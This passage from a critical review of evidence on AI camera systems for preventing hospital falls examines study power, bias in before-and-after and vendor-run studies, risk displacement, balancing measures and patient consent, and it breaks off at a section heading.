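Missing scores probably explain the reversal. The hospital's records had no Morse score for 828 admissions before installation and 506 afterwards, and patients without a score fell about twice as often as those with one. The researchers excluded admissions with missing data from the adjusted analysis, which appears to have removed 13 of the 37 falls.

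The paper does not show how many of the 13 falls were in each group, but an uneven split could reverse the result. If 11 of them happened before installation, the analysis would keep 15 falls among 2,496 monitored admissions and 9 among 2,174 earlier ones. The odds ratio would then be about 1.45 before risk adjustment.

The adjusted figure describes a different set of patients from the first, so it is not a more accurate version of it. Both intervals include a substantial benefit and a substantial harm, so the study does not establish either. For injuries, the adjusted interval runs from 0.634 to 31.431.

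### How large a study would have to be

The number of patient-days that a study needs depends on how common falls are and how large a reduction it aims to detect. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

Patient-days per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the falls per patient-day without and with the system. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance (its power) of detecting the effect if it is real.

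Suppose AI-PAM reduced the Chuncheon ward's rate by 20%, from 1.286 to 1.029 falls per 1,000 patient-days:

7.84 × 0.002315 ÷ 0.000257² ≈ 274,000 patient-days per group

Lee and colleagues had about 16,000 patient-days per group. If the system prevented a fifth of falls, their study had only about a 10% chance of detecting it. The ward supplied roughly 8,000 patient-days a year to the comparison, so one ward would need about 34 years with the system and another 34 without it to detect that effect reliably. Alternatively, about 70 such wards could take part for a year, half of them with cameras.

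Studies can be much smaller on wards where falls are common, or if the effect is large:

| Falls per 1,000 patient-days without cameras | Patient-days per group to detect a 20% reduction | Patient-days per group to detect a 50% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.286 | 274,000 | 37,000 |
| 5 | 71,000 | 9,400 |

Even if AI-PAM had halved the number of falls, the Chuncheon study would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting the reduction. A study of injuries would have to be far larger. At the ward's earlier injury rate, detecting a 20% reduction in injuries would take about 1.4 million patient-days per group.

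These figures are too low because the formula assumes that falls are independent and that every ward has the same underlying rate. One confused patient may fall three times in a week. If such clustering increased the variance by half, the first figure would rise from 274,000 to about 411,000. A trial that randomly assigned whole wards would need even more, because patients on the same ward share nurses, layout and routines.

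### Comparing monitored beds with unmonitored ones

A hospital that has cameras over only some of its beds can compare monitored and unmonitored patients over the same months, so changes over time don't skew the comparison. But staff usually decide who gets a monitored bed, so the two groups may differ.

In *Prevention of falls in hospitalized patients* (2025), Gervasi, Perego and colleagues evaluated Verso Vision, the Italian system that warns nurses when a patient tries to leave the bed. They studied 362 patients on medical and oncology wards in Bergamo over three months. Twenty beds had cameras, and some patients spent only part of their stay in one of these beds, so the researchers divided each stay into monitored and unmonitored periods.

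Patients had 5 falls in monitored periods (2.85 per 1,000 patient-days) and 15 in unmonitored ones (6.65 per 1,000 patient-days). The rate was 57% lower with the system. After adjustment for differences between patients, the estimated reduction was 79%. The larger figure makes sense because staff had put higher-risk patients in the monitored beds. Patients had a risk score of 2 or more in 46.9% of monitored periods and 17.9% of unmonitored ones.

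The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. Gervasi and colleagues report an unadjusted rate ratio of 0.43 with two different confidence intervals. One, from 0.12 to 1.24, is consistent with no effect, while the other, from 0.25 to 0.72, appears to rule out chance.

The narrower interval comes from a model that corrects for overdispersion, meaning counts that vary more than chance predicts. The correction scales the standard error according to how well the model fits. Because nearly every period here contains no falls, the measure of fit is very small regardless of how good the model is. The correction therefore seems to have roughly halved the standard error, although it was meant to allow for extra uncertainty, so the wider interval is more believable.

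The same problem probably affects the adjusted result. Undoing the correction would widen the plausible range for the reduction in falls from 62–88% to 37–93%. That would still favour Verso Vision, but the model estimates ten effects from only 20 falls and gives some strange results, such as an association between psychiatric abnormalities and 62% fewer falls. The researchers got a similar answer by weighting the data to make the groups more alike, but weighting cannot make up for having so few falls.

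Transfers between beds could also bias the results in favour of the system. The risk score includes falls since admission, so a patient who fell in an ordinary bed might be moved to a monitored one because of the fall. The study would then attribute the fall to the ordinary bed and any later days without a fall to the monitored one. Gervasi and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

The abstract lists 228 monitored and 355 unmonitored periods but gives a total of 580, three fewer than their sum. The results section gives 352 unmonitored periods, so the 355 is probably a typing error that doesn't affect the findings.

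The paper's discussion gives two accounts of the alerts that are hard to reconcile. According to one, the system correctly warned nurses about all five patients who fell in monitored beds, but the nurses could not get there in time. According to the other, nurses prevented a fall whenever the system warned them beforehand. The five falls suggest that response time limited the benefit even in this favourable study. None of the authors lists the system's maker as an employer. The hospital has approved a larger, one-year prospective study.

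In the Malaysian stroke unit, the system monitored only the 30 patients who had agreed to take part. One of them fell, compared with six patients on the whole ward the year before, and Danial and colleagues report this as an 83.33% reduction in falls. But 30 patients would be expected to have far fewer falls than a whole ward even without cameras.

If the ward admitted about 737 patients in 2023, as it did in 2024, about 0.8% of them fell that year, compared with 3.3% of the monitored group in 2024. This does not show that the system caused falls, because most participants were at high risk and the 3.3% comes from a single fall. A fair comparison would need the ward's total falls in 2024, but the paper gives only the total for the whole hospital, which rose from 37 to 49.

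Danial and colleagues also cite a power calculation to support their result, but the calculation uses the drop from six falls to one, which comes from the same flawed comparison. SmartPeep, which developed the system, employs at least one of the authors.

### Comparing the same wards before and after

#### Wards chosen after a bad year

Hospitals tend to try new fall-prevention systems where falls have recently been most common. Part of a high count is usually bad luck, which is unlikely to recur, so the next count will tend to be lower whatever the hospital does. This is called regression to the mean.

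Suppose ten identical wards average 20 falls a year each. By chance alone, the one with the most falls in a given year will typically have about 27. If the hospital then installs cameras in that ward and they have no effect, the ward will probably have about 20 falls the following year, a 26% reduction.

Lakeside Hospital in Nebraska installed camera-like sensors over all 60 beds of two units for a 12-month pilot. According to the Nebraska Hospital Association, it chose those units because their earlier inpatient figures were the highest. Choosing them was a sensible way to help the patients at greatest risk, but it may make any later improvement harder to attribute to the sensors.

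An American study of two medical units, both with depth sensors, shows how widely falls can ordinarily vary. *Evaluation of Sensor Technology to Detect Fall Risk and Prevent Falls* (Potter, Allen and colleagues, 2017) describes the second phase, in which one unit also received bed sensors and alerts for patients leaving their beds. Falls on that unit dropped by 54.1%, a statistically significant change, while falls on the other unit rose by 57.9%.

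| | Falls per 1,000 patient-days, first phase | Falls per 1,000 patient-days, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that added bed sensors | 4.84 | 2.22 |
| Comparison unit | 2.97 | 4.69 |

Calculating the first-phase rates from the second-phase rates and the percentage changes shows that the two units nearly swapped rates, and that their average fell by only about 11%. The new sensors may have helped, but nothing new happened on the comparison unit that would explain its large rise. If one unit's rate can rise by more than half without a known cause, a drop of about half on another is weak evidence on its own that the sensors worked.

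#### Ocuvera's studies

Brown Kramer and colleagues, four of whom worked for Ocuvera, report results from 13 small American hospitals. In the first stage, depth cameras recorded patients but sent nurses no alerts. In the second, nurses received alerts and video. Unassisted falls, in which nobody helped lower the patient to the floor, dropped from 26 to 11, and falls with injury dropped from 10 to 2.

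The paper reports these as reductions of 54% and 78% per 1,000 admissions. But only 4.3% of admissions took part in the study, and the paper does not make clear whether it counted falls among all patients or only participants.

If the unassisted falls were counted among all patients, the cameras probably did not cause the whole decrease. At the earlier rate, the hospitals would have had about 24 unassisted falls in the second stage, 13 more than they did. For the cameras to have prevented all 13, the 130 participants, fewer than 4% of admissions, would have had to account for more than half of the expected falls. This seems unlikely, even though most participants were at high risk.

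If only participants' falls were counted, the rates should be calculated from the number of participants. On that basis, the rate of unassisted falls dropped by 37% rather than 54%, from 26 falls among 193 patients to 11 among 130.

The result is also less certain when assisted falls are included. Nine happened in each stage, so the total went from 35 to 20, although the paper's table gives the second total as 22. The number of falls per admission dropped by 37%, with a plausible range from a 64% decrease to an 8% increase.

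A later installation gives somewhat better evidence. On a 36-bed medical and surgical unit, falls related to leaving the bed dropped from 15 in the year before nurses began receiving alerts to 3 in the year after. Chance is unlikely to explain a change this large. Total falls on the unit dropped by 52.2% between 2018 and 2019, a smaller decrease than for bed-exit falls. Bed-exit alerts would produce this pattern if they worked, whereas a general safety campaign should reduce other falls as well. But the company was reporting on its own product and had no comparison unit.

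Brown Kramer and colleagues estimate a 46% decrease in unassisted falls across 17 sites with 2,473 monitored patients. Combining sites reduces the influence of chance, but not that of regression to the mean or other improvements made at the same time.

#### Other changes on the ward

Installing cameras usually means training nurses, reviewing recent falls and deciding who answers an alert. Any of these steps could reduce falls without the cameras. *Hospital fall prevention practices and implementation strategies* (McNett et al., 2026) found that hospitals in the United States choose very different prevention practices and do too little to help staff follow them. The steps may matter particularly there, because a camera project could supply the missing training and attention.

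The pilot unit in Emory's lidar project had fewer total falls and fewer falls with injury, according to Health Data Management, but nurses also changed how they worked, so the sensors may not account for all of the difference. To separate the two effects, Emory could have introduced the new routines on some units without sensors and compared them with units that had both.

In March 2025, Emory Healthcare planned to install the system in eight inpatient units and said that further expansion was likely, pending the results. Making expansion depend on results is reasonable, but hospitals whose pilots fail may stop using the system and publish nothing. Published pilots would then show better results on average than the technology actually produces, even if each hospital reported its own numbers honestly.

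Falls at night dropped by 48% on an English dementia ward after Oxevision was installed. Patients with dementia may stay for months and fall repeatedly, so one discharge can change a ward's figures. If a ward had 50 falls at night in a year and one patient accounted for 20 of them, that patient's discharge alone would reduce the count by 40%.

### Companies' headline figures

Percentages in companies' marketing are often impossible to assess because the number of falls is missing. The title of Artisight's *How Bryan Health built staff trust, redeployed 10 FTEs from 1-to-1 care* goes on to claim a 40% reduction in falls with harm at the Nebraska hospital system. A drop from 10 such falls to 6 and a drop from 100 to 60 are both 40%:

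| Falls with harm before | Falls with harm after | Plausible range of the true change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 78% decrease to 65% increase |
| 100 | 60 | 56% decrease to 17% decrease |

The table assumes equal numbers of patient-days before and after. With the smaller counts, the system could have made falls with harm more common. With the larger counts, chance would be unlikely to explain the result, but other changes on the wards still could. Artisight itself largely credits the order in which Bryan Health made its changes, establishing staff trust before introducing AI. The hospital also moved the equivalent of ten full-time staff away from one-to-one care, so a hospital that bought only the software should not expect the same result.

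The choice of outcome can also make a result look more impressive. A company can report all falls, unassisted falls, falls with injury, falls from bed or falls at night, and chance will usually make some of these improve more than others. A hospital assessing a product should ask for results on all of these outcomes, with counts and patient-days, from every site that installed the system. It should also ask how many sites stopped using it.

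### Human observers and software that helps them

Studies of virtual sitters help to show what alerts alone may lack, but the evidence for sitters is mixed.

*Fall Prevention and Injury Reduction Utilizing Continuous Video Monitoring* (Hogan Quigley, Renz and Bradway, 2022) reports that the fall rate at a 244-bed hospital in the eastern United States decreased by 14%, from 3.93 to 3.37 per 1,000 patient-days, and that injuries decreased by 6%. Each sitter watched up to ten patients by video.

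The study compared January to March 2020 with April to June 2020, so the hospital introduced the sitters as the pandemic began. The hospital had fewer patients and had stopped planned operations, and infection control meant nurses took longer to enter some rooms. The hospital had planned to start on one unit, but because of COVID-19 it introduced the cameras everywhere at once, leaving no unit for comparison.

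The decrease was also small enough to be due to chance. During the six months, 93 patients fell. Assuming equal patient-days in both periods, the results are compatible with anything from a 43% decrease to a 29% increase. The financial result was clearer. Virtual sitters worked about 2,150 hours in place of about 7,000 hours of one-to-one sitting, which saved about $97,000 in pay and benefits before the cost of equipment. A hospital might reasonably adopt virtual sitters to save money, as long as falls do not increase.

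Ergai and colleagues (2024), whose study Lee and colleagues summarise, found that the rate of falls with injury dropped 39%, from 0.648 to 0.394 per 1,000 patient-days, in the six months after a virtual sitter programme began. The overall fall rate did not change. Sitters may have been unable to prevent most falls but brought nurses in time to soften some of them. Staff might also have become more likely to report harmless falls once cameras made them visible, which would hide a real decrease in the total.

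Reviews of video monitoring by human observers have reached different conclusions. ECRI examined seven before-and-after studies and two staff surveys and concluded that video monitoring consistently reduced falls and injuries, but warned that the results might be biased. An earlier review cited by Hogan Quigley and colleagues found that only 5 of 12 studies reported a decrease in falls, and none reported an increase.

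The most dramatic result in ECRI's review was a drop from 2.6 falls per 1,000 patient-days to none. This is encouraging, but how strong the evidence is depends on how long the hospital counted falls. Even if the true rate had not changed, the hospital would have had about a 7% chance of recording no falls in 1,000 patient-days, and about a 27% chance in 500.

Software might help sitters more than it helps nurses. Lee and colleagues cite Tyransky and colleagues (2025), who reported 59% fewer falls with virtual sitters whose screens highlighted shifts in a patient's centre of gravity. The programme also reduced sitter hours and bedside nurses' workload. Lee and colleagues suggest that the visual cues made the sitters' task less tiring and errors less likely.

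Software and sitters could plausibly work well together, because the software watches every patient continuously and the sitter judges which movements matter. But the 59% figure does not measure what the software added. Measuring that would require comparing sitters who had the software's cues with sitters who did not, with each sitter watching the same number of patients. Otherwise, a hospital that hired sitters and bought software at the same time could credit the software with preventing falls that the sitters prevented.

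### A trial with worn sensors

The evaluations of automated cameras described here did not assign patients or wards at random. The Australian AmbIGeM trial was better controlled than most of them and tested a similar alert system, but with wearable sensors instead of cameras. A small device in a vest pocket measured the patient's movement, and software sent alerts to nurses' phones when the patient sat up, stood or walked in a way that staff had marked as risky.

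AmbIGeM was a stepped-wedge trial, in which each ward starts with usual care and switches to the new system at a different time. Researchers can then compare wards with and without the system during the same months. The switching order in such trials is often random, but the registry entry, ANZCTR's *Investigating a novel technological solution to prevent falls in older people* (2017), classifies this trial as non-randomised. The researchers fixed the order of the three wards in advance to make installation easier. With so few wards, a random order would not have reliably evened out the differences between them.

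Researchers in the trial counted falls more thoroughly than those in the Chuncheon study. They used incident reports, asked the ward's team leader every day and searched patients' notes. A change in reporting was therefore less likely to be mistaken for a change in falls.

The system did not reduce falls among the 3,240 patients in the study. The adjusted fall rate was 1.41 times as high with the system as without it (confidence interval 0.85 to 2.34). For falls with injury, the ratio was 0.90 (0.38 to 2.14). The system is therefore unlikely to reduce total falls by much, but its effect on injuries remains uncertain.

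Cameras could do better than worn sensors because patients do not have to wear them. The AmbIGeM sensor had valid readings for only 49% of the median patient's time in the study. A fixed camera keeps working if the patient changes clothes or refuses to wear a device. But a nurse still has to reach the patient before the fall, so a camera that gave no more warning than the sensor could fail for the same reason.

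Falls did decrease on the trial's two geriatric wards, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result is more likely to be due to chance. Those wards were also the first two to switch, so their periods with and without the system covered different dates from those on the general medical ward. The finding is a good reason to test cameras on geriatric wards, where falls are common enough for a trial of manageable size.

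## Harms that monitoring can shift to other places, patients and staff

Risk displacement happens when a safety measure reduces one harm but causes an increase in another. For example, a camera system could reduce falls from bed but cause more falls in bathrooms, because nurses leave patients there to answer alerts.

Monitoring displaces harm when it increases harm elsewhere. If harm in an unmonitored area stays the same, that is a gap in coverage. Suppose a ward has 20 falls a year in bedrooms and 10 in bathrooms, and bedroom cameras halve the bedroom falls. If bathroom falls stay at 10, their share of all falls rises from a third to a half, but no harm has moved. If the cameras cause bathroom falls to rise to 14, they have prevented six falls overall instead of ten.

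The table lists five ways harm can shift or appear to shift. "Measured" means a study recorded the shift, "plausible" means only related data support it, and "absent" means there are no relevant data.

| Route | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A nurse leaves a patient in the bathroom to answer an alert | Plausible |
| Patients | Monitored patients take up time that nurses would have spent with others | Plausible |
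| Patients | Staff rely on software that misses more falls in some groups | Absent |
| Type of harm | A patient stays in bed to avoid alerts and loses strength | Plausible |
| Staff | Remote observers or nurses take over the work of bedside sitters | Measured for observers, plausible for nurses |
| Recording | Cameras reveal falls that nobody would have reported | Plausible |

### Falls outside the camera's view

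Researchers who count falls only in monitored rooms cannot tell whether falls have shifted to other places. Lee and colleagues, for example, left out falls in corridors because AI-PAM did not cover corridors. At least one trial of bed alarms had a similar problem. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty*, the protocol for the Melbourne alarm trial, reports that a Cochrane review excluded the earlier trial because its main outcome was falls at the bedside instead of all falls.

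*Implementation of a Continuous Video Monitoring Program to Decrease Inpatient Falls* (Kalafus, Hrdlicka and colleagues, 2025) compares falls in all locations at a Connecticut hospital during the 20 months before and the 20 months after it introduced virtual sitters. Total falls decreased from 343 to 257. If the programme caused this decrease, any shift of falls to bathrooms and corridors was too small to cancel it.

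Patients in the programme had 20 falls outside their rooms and 27 in view of a technician. The 20 falls show a gap in coverage, but the researchers do not report where patients fell before the programme, so it is unclear whether such falls became more common. To find out, a hospital would have to record the place of every fall before and after installation. It should also record whether a staff member had just left the patient to answer an alert.

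### Patients without a camera

The Connecticut hospital had 12 mobile cameras for 137 beds. Nurses requested one for a patient, and a supervisor could move a camera to someone with a greater need. The 257 falls after the change happened in these circumstances:

| Monitoring at the time of the fall | Falls |
|---|---|
| Patient never assigned a camera | 157 |
| Patient assigned a camera only after the fall | 43 |
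| Patient in view of a technician | 27 |
| Patient in the programme but outside the room | 20 |
| Patient's camera already moved to someone else | 10 |

In the study by Kalafus and colleagues, falls were not concentrated among unmonitored patients. There were 4.6 falls per 1,000 patient-days in view of a technician and about 3.7 for everyone else. The monitored patients were at higher risk, which probably explains their higher rate. Kalafus and colleagues suggest that more cameras could prevent more falls because most falls involved unmonitored patients, but about 91% of patient-days were also unmonitored.

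The hospital took cameras from 45 patients to give them to others, and ten falls happened after a camera had been moved. These falls come closest to shifting harm from one patient to another, because some might not have happened if the patients had kept their cameras. The patients who received the cameras may have avoided even more falls, so the decision could still have been right.

Shortages of monitoring capacity are common elsewhere. Harerimana and Mchunu describe a rehabilitation hospital that could monitor only 15 of its 115 beds at once. In another study they reviewed, 90% of patients who had unassisted falls met the criteria for monitoring. A comparison across 13 hospitals found a significant reduction in falls among high-risk patients but no significant change among other patients. This does not suggest that falls shifted to lower-risk patients, although the comparison could have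 missed a small increase.

None of these studies measured how much time nurses spent with unmonitored patients. A hospital could use call-bell response times as a rough guide. If patients without cameras waited longer after installation, nurses might be giving priority to camera alerts.

Monitoring could also put some patients at greater risk if the software works less well for them. Researchers have tested camera measurements of pulse on few people with dark skin, and the studies of fall detection described here do not compare accuracy by skin tone, body size or disability. If staff visited all patients less often because of the cameras, patients for whom the software worked poorly would lose the most protection.

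### Fewer falls but less walking

Staying in bed can prevent a fall, but it has its own dangers. In 2017 Matthew Growdon, Sharon Inouye and Ronald Shorr, who had led the 2012 trial of bed alarms, argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that hospitals' efforts to prevent falls were making older patients immobile. According to Hebrew SeniorLife's *Limiting Patient Mobility in Hospitals May Do More Harm than Good*, they cited an estimate that hospital patients spend more than 95% of their time in bed. Immobility may contribute to a period of weakness after discharge, when patients are more likely to lose abilities or return to hospital.

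The decline begins on the second day in hospital among patients aged 70 and over, according to research cited in *BOOSTing patient mobility and function on a general medical unit*. An older patient who stays in bed for a week to avoid a fall may therefore go home less able to walk safely.

Hospitals have reasons to accept less walking in exchange for fewer falls. *Safe Mobility in Hospitalised Older Adults* warns that "zero falls" goals can lead nurses to discourage walking for fear of punishment. In the United States, the federal health insurance agency does not reimburse hospitals for injuries from falls during a stay, and it penalises hospitals with poor results. Since these policies began, hospitals have relied more on unproven measures such as fall alarms, according to *Alarm with care*.

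Cameras could add to the problem, because many systems tell patients to stay in bed when they start to get up. In Connecticut, technicians recorded 6,384 times when they redirected a patient or otherwise averted a possible fall, or about one for each day of monitoring. Kalafus and colleagues do not report how often a nurse then helped the patient walk. Of 29 former patients who remembered the monitoring and answered a survey, 12 had not had a positive experience. Their complaints included a lack of privacy and frustration at being redirected.

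The Melbourne trial of removing pressure-sensor alarms provides the best available data on other harms, although it did not involve cameras or measure walking. Pu and colleagues recorded 1.74 new pressure injuries per 1,000 patient-days on wards with normal alarm use and 1.21 on wards that eliminated alarms. After adjustment, the wards that eliminated alarms had 0.40 fewer injuries per 1,000 patient-days, but the plausible range was 1.26 fewer to 0.46 more. Staff physically restrained about 1% of patients with or without alarms, and the 2012 trial also found no effect on restraint.

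Removing a safety measure can also have side effects. On the wards that eliminated alarms, the share of patients with a call bell within reach was six percentage points lower after adjustment. The study compared many such details, so this difference could be due to chance. Patients on these wards were disturbed by alarms less often, but their overall sleep quality did not improve significantly.

In *Nurses’ experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care*, nurses said alarm noise disturbed sleep and agitated patients, particularly those with cognitive impairment. Silent camera alerts could avoid this harm, although a recorded voice in the room could cause it too.

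Growdon, Shorr and Inouye want fall measures to take account of the benefits of walking, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World*. An invented comparison shows how much this could matter:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Falls per 1,000 patient-days | 4 | 3 |
| Walking per patient per day | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Hours of walking per 1,000 patient-days | 333 | 83 |
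| Falls per 1,000 hours of walking | 12 | 36 |

Ward B looks safer by the usual measure, but it has three times as many falls for each hour patients walk. Neither rate alone is enough to judge safety, since many falls happen when patients are not walking, and patients who walk more may have been stronger to begin with.

A nurse who receives a camera alert can help the patient walk to the toilet instead of keeping them in bed. For *Expanding the Design Space for Fall Prevention in Acute Orthopedic Hospital Care*, Ehn, Revenäs and Tobiasson (2025) observed or interviewed eight staff on a Swedish ward and found that fall prevention was part of all their contact with patients. They suggest that technology could also support the coaching staff already do, by helping patients practise moving safely during everyday activities.

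### Who takes over the sitters' work

Hospitals often report how many hours of bedside sitting they save without subtracting the hours of the people who watch the screens. The Connecticut hospital reported both:

| Hours over 20 months | Before | With virtual sitters |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside sitters | 28,560 | 2,800 |
| Remote technicians | 0 | 14,560 |
| Total | 28,560 | 17,360 |

Bedside sitting decreased by 90%, but total observation time decreased by 39%. More than half of the 25,760 hours removed from the bedside moved to the technicians' office.

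The hospital's savings also depend on what it counts. Kalafus and colleagues put the total at $3.2 million, but only about $160,000 of that came from lower spending on staff and equipment. They calculated the other 95% by multiplying the 86 fewer falls by $35,365, an average cost per fall taken from another study. Falls with injury only decreased from 29 to 27, so almost all of the reduction was in harmless falls. The average includes falls that broke hips, so it probably overstates what those harmless falls would have cost.

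The technicians' 6,384 possible falls averted do not measure safety. The hospital had only 343 falls in the previous 20 months, so most of those patients would not have fallen even if nobody had intervened. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot know how many of these falls would have happened.

A saving can also look safe when a study is too small to detect harm. At the University of California, San Francisco, three units cut their use of bedside sitters by an average of 30%, and falls did not increase over the next two months. JBI's *Increasing capacity to prevent patient falls in an acute care inpatient setting* presents this as showing that video could be just as effective as a sitter.

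Two months is too short to show that the change did not increase falls. If three such units normally had 16 falls in two months and the change raised the expected number to 21, they would still have about a one in six chance of recording 16 or fewer. Even the ten-month Melbourne trial could not rule out a substantial increase in falls when wards eliminated alarms.

Removing sitters does not necessarily make nurses' work harder. *An Experience Sampling Analysis of the Impact of Video Monitoring Technology* (Kluemper et al., 2023) compared days with video monitoring to days with bedside sitters. Its 524 survey responses from 74 nurses in Alaska and Washington state showed less burnout with video, according to Belli (2023). One likely reason is that hospitals often take sitters from the ward's own staff, so video leaves more people to help with other patients.

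AvaSure, which sells virtual sitter systems, states in *Virtual Sitting a Resource Gain for Nurses, Study Finds* (2023) that it supported the research. The result may also not apply to hospitals that eliminate the sitters' jobs, because nurses there would lose the extra help and still have to respond when a virtual sitter called.

The effect on nurses is least clear for software that alerts them directly. Harerimana and Mchunu found that studies of these systems did not measure the extra work for bedside staff. The Swiss study of radar alerts did measure nurses' time, but it compared the radar only with floor mats, not with having no alerts.

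Remote monitoring can also strain the staff who do it. In Connecticut, one technician watched up to 12 patients. Two of the four technicians agreed to be interviewed. They were enthusiastic about the job but described feeling isolated in an emergency, when they could only watch and rely on the ward staff to act.

### Cameras that make care look worse

Better recording can make falls seem to increase while care improves. If true falls drop from 50 to 40 a year but staff report 95% of them instead of 70%, recorded falls rise from 35 to 38.

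Cameras reveal some harm that hospitals would otherwise miss. The Connecticut technicians recorded 22 incidents of physical or verbal mistreatment, and Kalafus and colleagues report several cases of visitors mistreating patients. A hospital that compared reports from before and after installation could wrongly conclude that the cameras had made mistreatment more common.

The size of this effect is unknown for falls. A hospital could measure it by recording video for a few months before switching on the alerts, then having reviewers check equal amounts of video from before and after the change against incident reports. Falls with serious injury are a useful second check because staff are unlikely to miss a broken hip, even without a camera.

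Unattended bed exits rose sevenfold at the five hospitals with fixed Ocuvera cameras. A change in which patients were under the cameras, or in how readily nurses let them get up, is a more likely cause than better recording. Harerimana and Mchunu suggest that better recording may explain the rise, but the cameras were already recording before nurses received alerts.

### The IMPORTANT project

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality funded a project to study falls, pressure injuries and infections together. The project's final report, *IMProving Outcomes Related to Patients Through Advanced Nursing Technology (IMPORTANT)* by Sun, Dykes and colleagues, describes a year of monitoring on two medical and surgical units in Queens, New York. The project ended in March 2023.

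The wall-mounted camera system, later renamed AUGi, is the same product that staff used in the American assisted-living study. It obscured the images and recorded when nurses were at the bedside. Coloured lights reminded nurses when they had missed an hourly round or had not handed over at the bedside to the next nurse.

| | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rounds completed | 35.1% | 52.7% |
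| Bedside handovers completed | 3% | 20.7% |

Both figures improved by about 18 percentage points, but the earlier ones came from a preliminary study whose data were too different to compare statistically. The measures were also easy to meet. Standing at the bedside for more than five seconds counted as a completed nursing round. A handover was supposed to last more than a minute, but the average was 50 seconds, so the software or the analysis must have counted some that were too short.

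The system recorded 408,588 interactions between nurses and patients. On average, a nurse spent 9.4 minutes with each patient in a 12-hour shift. The abstract gives this as the total for all patients, but the detailed results show that it is per bed. With about seven patients, a nurse spent roughly 70 minutes of the shift at the bedside.

Sun and colleagues suggest using remote monitoring to avoid redundant visits, so that nurses have time for more meaningful ones. That could work if nurses spent the saved time with patients. But a nurse may notice a sore heel during a visit that seems redundant for preventing falls, so reducing visits could increase pressure injuries.

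The project was designed to test such links by relating nurses' time with each patient to later falls, pressure injuries and infections. This analysis was unfinished when the final report appeared because of delays, many of them due to COVID-19. The researchers expected to complete it by May 2024 but do not appear to have published the results.

Even if the researchers had finished the analysis, they could not have compared patients with and without the system, because every bed had it. Sicker patients also receive more visits and suffer more complications, which can make visits look harmful. At the usual hospital rate, the 37 beds would have had only about 34 to 56 falls in a year, and probably fewer of some infections.

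### What a hospital should track

A camera system can appear successful without reducing harm. In a hypothetical 30-bed ward that is full all year, cameras cover the shared bedrooms but not the single rooms, bathrooms or corridors. After the cameras are installed, nurses answer alerts quickly, but they spend less time in the single rooms and sometimes leave patients alone in the bathroom. They also encourage patients to stay in bed.

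| Events in a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in covered rooms | 30 | 20 |
| Falls elsewhere on the ward | 18 | 24 |
| All falls | 48 | 44 |
| Falls with injury in covered rooms | 6 | 4 |
| Falls with injury elsewhere | 6 | 8 |
| New pressure injuries | 12 | 15 |
| All injuries | 24 | 27 |

Falls in monitored rooms drop by a third, but total falls drop by only 8%. The number of falls with injury stays at 12, because falls on hard bathroom floors cause more injuries in this example. The combined number of falls with injury and pressure injuries rises from 24 to 27.

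A manager who saw only the first row would expand the system. The other rows are balancing measures, which a hospital tracks to see whether an improvement in one harm has worsened another. Each route needs at least one:

| Route | Balancing measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Place | All falls, by location | More falls in bathrooms, corridors or single rooms |
| Patients | Falls and call-bell waits among patients without cameras | More falls or longer waits |
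| Type of harm | Pressure injuries, restraint, daily walking, and walking ability at discharge compared with admission | More injuries or restraint, or less walking |
| Staff | Combined hours of sitters, remote observers and nurses answering alerts | Bedside sitting decreases but total work does not |
| Recording | Share of falls on sampled video that staff reported | A change in this share between periods |

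On psychiatric wards, staff may skip rounds when they can take a reading from a screen, so hospitals should track completed in-person observations. Where hospitals use cameras to score staff, they should also check tasks the cameras don't count.

The ward would have too few falls to show whether the risk of falling outside covered rooms had changed. The rise there from 18 to 24 falls is compatible with anything from a 28% decrease in risk to more than a doubling. A hospital should therefore combine results from many wards and compare them with wards that have not yet installed cameras. Changes in walking and call-bell waits would reveal problems sooner, because staff can measure them every day instead of waiting for a patient to be hurt.

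## Consent, regulation and hospital oversight

Patients cannot switch off a ceiling camera the way they can take off a wrist monitor, so whether they can refuse camera monitoring depends on the hospital's rules and how staff apply them.

### Three consent models

Under a notice-only model, the hospital tells patients about the camera, often with a poster, and monitors everyone. Under an opt-out model, the camera is on unless the patient objects. Under an opt-in model, it stays off until the patient agrees.

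Suppose that on a ward of 12 patients, five would agree to monitoring if asked, two would object, and five are too unwell to answer or simply do not reply. The hospital would monitor all 12 if it only had to give notice, 10 under an opt-out rule and five under an opt-in rule. The difference between opt-out and opt-in comes entirely from patients who give no answer, who may include many of those on psychiatric and dementia wards.

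| | Detained patient | Confused patient | Patient in a shared room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Can neither refuse nor leave | May not understand the notice | Can avoid the camera only by moving |
| Opt-out | May fear that objecting will delay discharge | May not know there is anything to object to | One objection affects every bed in view |
| Opt-in | Can refuse, but may agree in order to seem cooperative | Needs someone else to decide | Everyone in view has to agree |

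Camden and Islington NHS Foundation Trust in London had trouble with consent when it tried a camera system on a 12-bed women's psychiatric ward. *Vision-based patient monitoring systems (VBPMS) in mental health wards* (Odunlade, Pithouse and Hasler, 2022) reports that opinion within the trust was divided. Some saw the camera as a safety measure like ordinary observation, which staff carry out whether or not the patient agrees. But a nurse who looks in every 15 minutes makes no recording and leaves the patient alone between checks. A few patients strongly opposed the system, and the trust later accepted that it had paid too little attention to privacy in patients' only private space.

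A strict opt-in rule can exclude confused patients, who are the most likely to fall. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows staff to decide in the best interests of an adult who cannot make the decision. Staff should consult the family, but a relative cannot consent on the patient's behalf without legal authority, such as a lasting power of attorney. The patient may regain the ability to decide within days, as often happens after delirium, so staff need to ask again.

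The hospital in Chuncheon uses written consent for AI-PAM. Getting consent was probably easier there than it would be elsewhere, because the ward generally did not admit people with substantial cognitive impairment. But its rooms hold up to five patients, and if each has a 90% chance of agreeing, all five will agree only 59% of the time. If a patient refuses, the hospital must move someone, switch the camera off for the whole room or have the software ignore that patient's bed. The patient could move to a single room if one is free, because AI-PAM does not cover those.

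### English guidance since 2022

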